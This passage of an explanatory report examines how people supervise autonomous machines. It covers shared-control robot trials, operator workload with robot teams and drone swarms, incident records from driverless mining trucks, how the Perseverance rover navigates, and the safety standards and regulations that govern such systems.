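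The advantage disappeared with a real robot. Twelve people searched part of a university building for toy victims and hazard signs, this time doing the conditions in varying order:

| Who could switch modes | Average time | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (joystick only) | 366 seconds | – |
| The person | 328 seconds | 9 |
| The person or the software | 350 seconds | 15 |

People were significantly faster when they alone decided when to switch between joystick and autonomous control than when they had only the joystick. When the software could also switch, their times did not differ significantly from either of these. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a "conflict for control". For example, when some people drove closer to a sign to read it, the software treated this as a lack of progress and took over, and they took control back.

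Trials in which the software made more switches also took longer. The conflict may have slowed people down, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

The same conflict could easily arise outdoors. If an operator stops an excavator to look at a possible boundary stone, a controller that measures only progress towards the goal would start digging again. A better controller would have to infer why the operator had stopped, which is much harder than measuring speed.

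These results support a middle level of autonomy, at least if the person chooses when to switch. In an earlier simulation by the same group, switching also beat pure joystick driving and pure autonomy in various circumstances. But the researchers had added sensor noise to disrupt the autonomy in one part of the course and a mental puzzle to distract the driver in another, so being able to switch was almost bound to help. Switching helps much less on a site where the robot copes everywhere, as the later CSIRO missions showed.

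### Does less interaction mean less attention?

Fan-out assumes that once a person stops interacting with a robot, they are free to do something else. In the Jet Propulsion Laboratory test, this was not true. One experienced user drove each course twice by remote control and twice with autonomous behaviours:

| Course | Time spent interacting, remote control | Time spent interacting, more autonomy |
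|---|---|---|
| Roads | 92–99% | 26–30% |
| Grass, kerb and stairs | 79–81% | 45–51% |

Autonomy sharply reduced how much the user interacted with the robot, especially on the roads. At 28% interaction, the fan-out formula would give 1/0.28, which rounds down to three robots. But the user watched the screen throughout every run because the robot couldn't detect drops such as kerbs and might drive in front of a moving car, so the real fan-out was one. Morfopoulos and colleagues concluded that the robot needed better obstacle detection before the user could look away.

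The autonomous runs weren't faster overall either. The robot usually moved between waypoints faster than a person would have driven it. But the user could choose only one waypoint at a time from the camera view, and setting up each one used up the time this saved.

A recent trial shows how the same gap between interaction and attention affects a team of robots. Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, tested software for supervising several robots in a Swiss quarry, where the loose soil and degraded ground resembled conditions on the Moon. February snow and wet soil made the robots more likely to slip and sink. One main operator, working at six screens, marked places to explore or measure, and the software divided them among the robots. Geologists at a second station chose the exact spots to measure.

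The team had prepared five robots, but water damage put one out of action before the final 40-minute mission. The remaining four succeeded in 82% of their measurement tasks. The developers report an "autonomy ratio" of 86%, yet the operator was busy for 78% of the mission:

- 31% driving robots by remote control
- 27% actively monitoring
- 20% troubleshooting

The two figures are compatible because the autonomy ratio is calculated over the robots' combined time and leaves out monitoring. On average, each robot needed unplanned manual driving for 8.5% of the mission. One person driving four robots in turn would need four times that, or 34% of the mission, which is close to the 31% recorded. With monitoring added, an operator can be busy for most of the day even when each robot rarely needs manual driving.

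Some of the operator's work came from specific faults. The robot that detected rocks automatically was damaged, so the operator had to mark them by hand. Another robot had a software and network problem and needed manual driving for 17% of the mission, compared with 0.1% for the most independent robot. Oberacker and colleagues still think 78% is too high for long missions, because an operator needs spare attention when something fails.

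They recommend adding a second person just to drive robots that need help, and aim eventually to run about ten robots with two or three operators. That is between three and five robots per operator, close to the bottom of the range of four to eight semi-autonomous robots per person that Robinson and colleagues cite from earlier research.

### One person and a hundred vehicles

Some trials have used far larger groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, 2023) studied DARPA's OFFSET program, which sent groups of small drones and ground vehicles on missions at US Army urban training sites. In the final exercise, one person commanded more than 100 vehicles.

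*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a virtual-reality display through which the commander gave tactics to single vehicles or whole teams. The commander didn't attend to each vehicle. Oregon State University compares the role to that of a quarterback, who chooses a play and makes small adjustments. If 100 vehicles are grouped into teams of ten, for example, a commander who gives orders by team has only ten teams to track.

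The researchers asked commanders about their workload every ten minutes, and also used body sensors in the final exercise. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. Adams told The Corvallis Advocate that the research was a first step towards using such large groups, and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

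This approach suits jobs where the vehicles are cheap and interchangeable. If one small drone out of 100 gets stuck, the commander can leave it and send another, but a contractor can't abandon a 12-ton excavator halfway along a trench, so someone has to spend time on each stoppage.

Saying that one person oversees a swarm can also leave out many others who help run it. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the human work into five roles. The swarm commander set the objectives without directly commanding the vehicles, while a separate operator kept track of the situation. An engineer monitored the swarm's health, an officer ran field operations, and support staff worked on the ground. A farmer comparing robot systems by the number of machines per supervisor would also need to know who changes the batteries and who frees the machines that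 get stuck.

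## Why do some highly autonomous machines stay reliable?

Driverless haul trucks have worked in mines since 2008, and NASA's Perseverance rover has done most of its driving on Mars with nobody steering. These long records suggest that reliability doesn't always fall as people hand over more of the work. But people rule out much of what could go wrong before either machine sets off.

### How mines make room for driverless trucks

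A haul truck takes rock from an excavator to a crusher or dump, then drives back for more. Komatsu (2026), which sold the first commercial driverless system, has put 1,000 of its largest autonomous trucks into service, including a model that carries 290 tonnes. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. The full count includes trucks that are equipped to run autonomously but may still have drivers.

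A mine has steep ramps, dust and roads that move as the digging advances. But the mining company controls the whole site and decides who may enter. Staff draw the roads, intersections and turning loops on a digital map, and a control room assigns each driverless truck its work. A truck's "permission line" is the stretch of road it is about to use. Drivers of other vehicles nearby see these lines on a screen so they can keep clear.

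The system also puts a virtual safety bubble around other vehicles, and a truck brakes if its path would enter one. Staff can lock part of the map to keep trucks out while people work there. Caterpillar's *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem* describes additional protection from onboard sensors, which detect obstacles so the truck can slow down or stop.

The job is narrow. A truck follows a known road, backs up to an excavator and tips its load at the location the control room assigns. It does not have to identify which rocks a farmer wants to keep.

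Driverless haul trucks have a good safety record. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, report that the rate of haul truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia fell by more than 90% over the four years when driverless trucks were being introduced. Rio Tinto had about a tenth as many near-collisions at its autonomous sites as at those with drivers. Both figures come from mining companies' own records. Driverless haulage also brings new traffic controls, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement is due to the driving software.

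Evidence on productivity is weaker. Langford, writing for a mining trade site, puts the average gain over manual fleets at 15–25% but doesn't show how it was calculated. At the Roy Hill mine in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). That average of over 6 million tonnes per truck shows that the trucks keep working, but not how often they needed help.

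Driverless trucks also create work in the control room. One controller told a researcher that each controller looks after 25 trucks on average, far more than the four to eight robots per person that earlier research suggested. This is possible partly because the controller mostly plans and directs traffic. The work is still demanding. In several control rooms, another researcher saw controllers go up to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, without a break.

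### What the controls missed

On a night shift in August 2014, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop around to an excavator. A manned water cart, which sprays roads to keep down dust, was coming the other way. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* found that the intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told drivers about it.

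The water cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but its driver realised too late that the truck was going to turn. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged. The accident happened despite every layer of protection being present, because the mine had added a road to the software but not to the site.

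Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 summaries of incidents involving driverless trucks that the state regulator published between 2010 and 2021. In the most common type, a staffed vehicle crossed a truck's permission line. This happened in 18 cases, seven of which ended in a collision. Some drivers had misread their screens, and one was distracted by a screen mounted between the front seats. Another drove through an intersection less than 10 metres from a truck, probably trusting it to stop.

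The regulator published these summaries to warn the industry, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate. They do show where the controls are weakest, which is often where people and trucks share a road.

Another ten incidents involved trucks losing traction on wet roads. How quickly a truck can stop on a downhill slope depends on its grip:

deceleration = g × (grip × cos θ − sin θ)

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

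Here g is 9.81 m/s², θ is the angle of the slope, and grip is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road. In one incident, a truck was driving down a 7° ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels began to slide, apparently because there was too much water on the ramp. If the grip is 0.6 on a dry road and 0.3 on a wet one, the truck needs 18 metres to brake in the dry and 49 metres in the wet. A sensor that detects obstacles 40 metres away would therefore give the truck enough room to stop on the dry road but not on the wet one.

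The controllers can't detect how slippery a road is, so they depend on people in the pit to tell them when to slow the trucks down. If nobody does, a truck can work exactly as designed and still slide off the road.

### How Perseverance drives itself

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). It had covered 45.22 kilometres in five and a half years, while the earlier rover Opportunity took almost 15 years to drive that far (collectSPACE, 2026).

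Nobody can steer it live. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* puts the delay between a command and the rover's response at about 20 minutes, so engineers send a plan and wait for the results. The rover's navigation software, ENav, then repeats these steps, which *MLNav* (2022) describes:

1. It uses pairs of camera images to build a height map of the ground ahead.
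2. It ranks possible paths by how well they lead towards the goal, without yet checking whether they are safe.
3. It checks the paths for collisions, starting at the top of the list.
4. It chooses a path that passes. If none near the top does, it works through the rest of the list.

*Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) explains that the safety check estimates the lowest and highest position each wheel could reach, then tests the path against the worst combination. Suppose the left wheels could end up 0 to 10 centimetres above a reference level and the right wheels 20 to 40, with 2 metres between the two sides. The rover would tilt by about 7° if each side were at the middle of its range, but by 11° in the worst case. With a limit of 10°, the software would reject the path.

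This caution sometimes rules out safe paths, and the checks take up most of ENav's computing time. In *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020), researchers trained software to move promising paths up the list, while the original check still had to approve them. A wrong prediction could therefore waste time but couldn't get a dangerous path approved.

As it drives, the rover also checks its progress by tracking features in its camera images. This method, called visual odometry, shows when the wheels are slipping. If they slip too much, or the software repeatedly fails to track the ground, the rover stops and waits for engineers. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that many drives ended this way on a loose slope of 15–20° that had looked easy in advance.

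Tracking has worked 99.83% of the time, but the failures are concentrated in a few places. One visually bland 75-metre stretch accounted for 34 of them, or 42% of the total up to December 2025. That stretch made up less than 0.2% of the distance driven, so its failure rate per metre was about 400 times the rate elsewhere. As with the forest robot, the average doesn't show how much reliability varies with the ground.

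### How much of the driving is autonomous?

NASA's usual figure is that Perseverance has done more than 90% of its driving autonomously. Maimone and colleagues give the same figure, but their breakdown by driving mode up to December 2025 is less clear:

| What the rover does | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Finds its own way around obstacles | 31.9 km | 75% |
| Follows the route from Earth, but stops for obstacles | 0.3 km | 0.6% |
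| Follows the route from Earth without reacting to obstacles | 9.9 km | 23% |

They don't explain the difference between 75% and 90%. The higher figure may use a broader definition, since over 99% of the driving used visual odometry in some way. The 75% figure is safer for comparing how much control people have handed over, because it covers only driving in which the rover could choose its own way around an obstacle.

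People on Earth still make many of the decisions for the Perseverance rover. They choose where it goes, mark areas it must avoid, and set limits on tilt and slip. They also normally set the waypoints, although generative AI did this for two drives in December 2025, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the mission.

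The Perseverance rover needs little help while driving partly because many people have studied the ground beforehand. Its robotics team has had up to 60 engineers, though they also look after its arm and drill. A driverless mine couldn't afford a team like that for each truck.

### Controlled or forgiving environments

In a 2026 review that helps explain what the two cases have in common, the research group Epoch AI assessed robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. It looked at reliability, speed, cost and how well the robots' skills carry over to new places. Navigation was the most mature area. Most object-handling tasks were still in the laboratory, apart from simple ones such as picking items in a warehouse.

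Epoch AI concluded that "autonomy works where the environment is controlled or forgiving". A warehouse is controlled because its owner can design it around the robot. Navigation is often forgiving because small errors in position rarely matter. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course, but it can't grasp a glass if its gripper is 10 centimetres off. The review cites haul trucks and the Perseverance rover as examples of autonomy in harsh places.

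Some of Epoch AI's evidence on reliability is indirect. For example, it infers success rates well above 99% for underwater robots from years of commercial use, because no official figures exist, but customers might keep using a less reliable robot if it is cheap to rescue. It also describes haul trucks as needing "minimal human oversight", which is hard to reconcile with their controllers being unable to take a break.

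The haul trucks fit the "controlled" half of the pattern well. Their failures support it too, because many happened where control broke down: on wet roads, at an unmarked intersection, or where a person drove into a truck's path. Without this evidence from failures, the pattern could be circular, because anyone can call an environment controlled after seeing a robot succeed there.

A 2019 dozer accident in New South Wales shows how weak a control can be when it is only a procedure. A trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous dozers from a remote station. The procedure barred staffed machines from working in an active dozer's lane, but an excavator was working right behind one of the dozers, and the two collided. NSW Resources' *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* found that piled-up material had blocked the excavator operator's view, and that the two operators hadn't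 established where all the dozers were.

Perseverance is a harder case. Nobody can level the ground on Mars or put up signs, and a rover that gets badly stuck may never get free. But Mars has no traffic, and the rover can usually wait for hours without harm. Engineers can also send it somewhere else, as they did when its wheels slipped by more than 94% on sandy slopes near bedrock they wanted to study.

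A "forgiving" environment can therefore be one where delays do little harm or one where mistakes do little harm. If only delays are harmless, a machine can still work well by detecting trouble early and stopping. A robot harvesting fruit before a storm has the opposite problem, because a bruised apple hardly matters but a day's delay could ruin the crop. This distinction also makes Epoch AI's pattern more useful to a contractor, who can assess the consequences of a pause and of a wrong move separately.

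### How the safeguards work

When Perseverance landed, its operating envelope limited autonomous driving to a tilt of 16°, based on tests of an earlier rover design in pure sand. That limit was enough for nearly all its driving for three years. Then, for two months in 2024, the ground was so steep or rocky that the rover couldn't use autonomous navigation at all. Engineers raised the limit after running simulations, and the rover then climbed slopes above 20° by itself.

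The rover's autonomy fell during those two months because the engineers wouldn't accept the extra risk. The limit was enforceable because the rover can measure its tilt. Restricting a truck to dry roads gives little protection if the truck can't detect water and nobody reports it.

Separate obstacle detection protects against errors in the map or plan. If the traffic system misses one dangerous situation in 100, and the truck's own sensors independently miss one in 100, both will miss only one in 10,000. But both could also fail together, for example if dust blocks the sensors while a radio fault hides a vehicle's position. If that happens in one situation in 1,000, the combined failure rate is about 11 in 10,000, and improving either system alone will barely reduce it.

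The Perseverance rover can now find its position by matching its images to a map made from orbit. The fast processor that does this has faulty memory, so the software runs the calculation at least twice and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. In the first full test, in February 2026, one attempt failed and the next two agreed. Repeating the calculation guards against random memory errors, but not against a mistake in the map, which would affect every run equally.

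A safe stop limits the damage when the other safeguards don't solve the problem. Remote operators then get the machine moving again, sometimes without steering it. After visual odometry had stopped two drives on the bland stretch of ground, engineers judged that the surface was firm and the rover unlikely to sink. For the next drive, they required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres, because the rover can still free itself after its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward. The rover then crossed the stretch.

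A machine can also drop to a lower level of autonomy, for example by letting a person drive it past an obstacle, but the change needs care. In one mine incident, a person on board a truck accidentally switched it to manual mode, and 15 seconds later it ran up onto the bank of earth beside the road. In another, a worker restarted a stopped truck and drove it into the path of a driverless one. The restarted truck's system for broadcasting its position hadn't fully started, and the driver had no warning of this.

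### When stopping makes things worse

Stopping a moving machine can be dangerous. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that hard braking may be the wrong response when a truck starts to slide. Several trucks in the incident summaries left their lane, braked hard and kept sliding.

Restarting can also be dangerous. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes how two driverless trucks stopped after a communications trailer failed. The mine sent two operators to drive them away. The trucks had stopped only because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, but everyone assumed that the trucks had lost theirs and couldn't move by themselves.

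As the operators went to board, someone deactivated the last of those vehicles. This removed the safety bubble that was holding the trucks, so they sounded their horns and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear. The trucks had been in "exception" mode, a temporary stop, when they should have been in "suspended" mode. Lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but the operators didn't notice them.

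In 2019 a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped when it lost its wi-fi connection, then reversed into a parked truck after the connection returned. The company said its autonomous system hadn't failed, and that its trucks had safely driven 24.7 million kilometres since 2012, according to *Not so autonomous*. Australia's Mining Monthly reports a similar collision in Queensland, where a driverless truck reversed into an excavator when the connection came back after a communications breakdown. The excavator's operator had left the cab during the breakdown.

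In all three cases, the trucks stopped as they should have, and the danger came when they started again. A safer design would keep each truck stopped until a person had checked the area and released it. A ten-minute outage that stops 25 trucks already loses more than four hours of truck work, and releasing them one by one would add to that. A mine with frequent outages would be under pressure to skip the checks, so a more reliable network may also make restarts safer.

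### What the rules require

ISO 17757 is an international safety standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in mining and earthmoving machines. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite its 2019 edition and think that existing standards and guidance pay too little attention to how people work with the technology. Misread screens and misunderstood modes come up repeatedly in the accident record, which supports their view.

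The equivalent for farm machines is ISO 18497. In 2024, a four-part version replaced the single 2018 standard. It covers machine design, obstacle protection, the zones where machines may work autonomously, and test methods. Such standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

The EU's binding Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It allows autonomous mobile machines to operate with an empty cab. Where relevant, they must let a supervisor remotely receive information, including warnings of danger, and stop the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate if this supervisory function isn't active.

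California has taken a stricter approach to tractors. Its workplace safety rules required an operator at the controls of moving, self-propelled farm equipment, with narrow exceptions, and in 2022 the state's standards board rejected a petition from the tractor maker Monarch to change this. Compliance is easy to check, but the requirement does not loosen when a manufacturer improves obstacle detection. It also leaves the operator with little to do, which is how supervisors lose track of what a machine is doing.

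*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, sets out a more detailed approach. It would test a robot's AI model, then the complete robot, and finally authorise one robot to do one kind of task at one site. The authorisation has six levels, from remote control (A0) to unrestricted autonomy (A5). No robot can be approved for A5, because Eide and Holt think current evidence can't justify a robot working with no supervision and no limits on its operating conditions. Neither the haul trucks nor Perseverance would need that level.

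Learning from experience is part of the highest level on the field-robot scale, but ARC limits the level of robots that learn. Under ARC, a robot that learns on site can't go above A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet is normally limited to A2, because such a robot may no longer behave like the one the assessors tested. If a robot stops meeting its conditions, its authorisation is suspended and it automatically drops one level.

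ARC also requires a robot in trouble to secure anything it is holding, announce its status, move to a safe position, notify the person responsible and wait, rather than simply stop. Moving to a safe position would help when a robot is blocking a road, though a sliding truck may be unable to do it.

At level A3, for example, a robot in an institution such as a care home would need at least 400 hours of supervised work with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. Under the exponential model, a robot that needs help every 400 hours on average has a 74% chance of passing a 400-hour test, but one that needs help every 200 hours on average has a 41% chance.

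Eide and Holt describe these thresholds as proposals that nobody has yet validated. Field robots would need different thresholds anyway, because ARC's three types of site are controlled industrial settings, certified institutions and private homes, and a farm or forest doesn't fit any of them.
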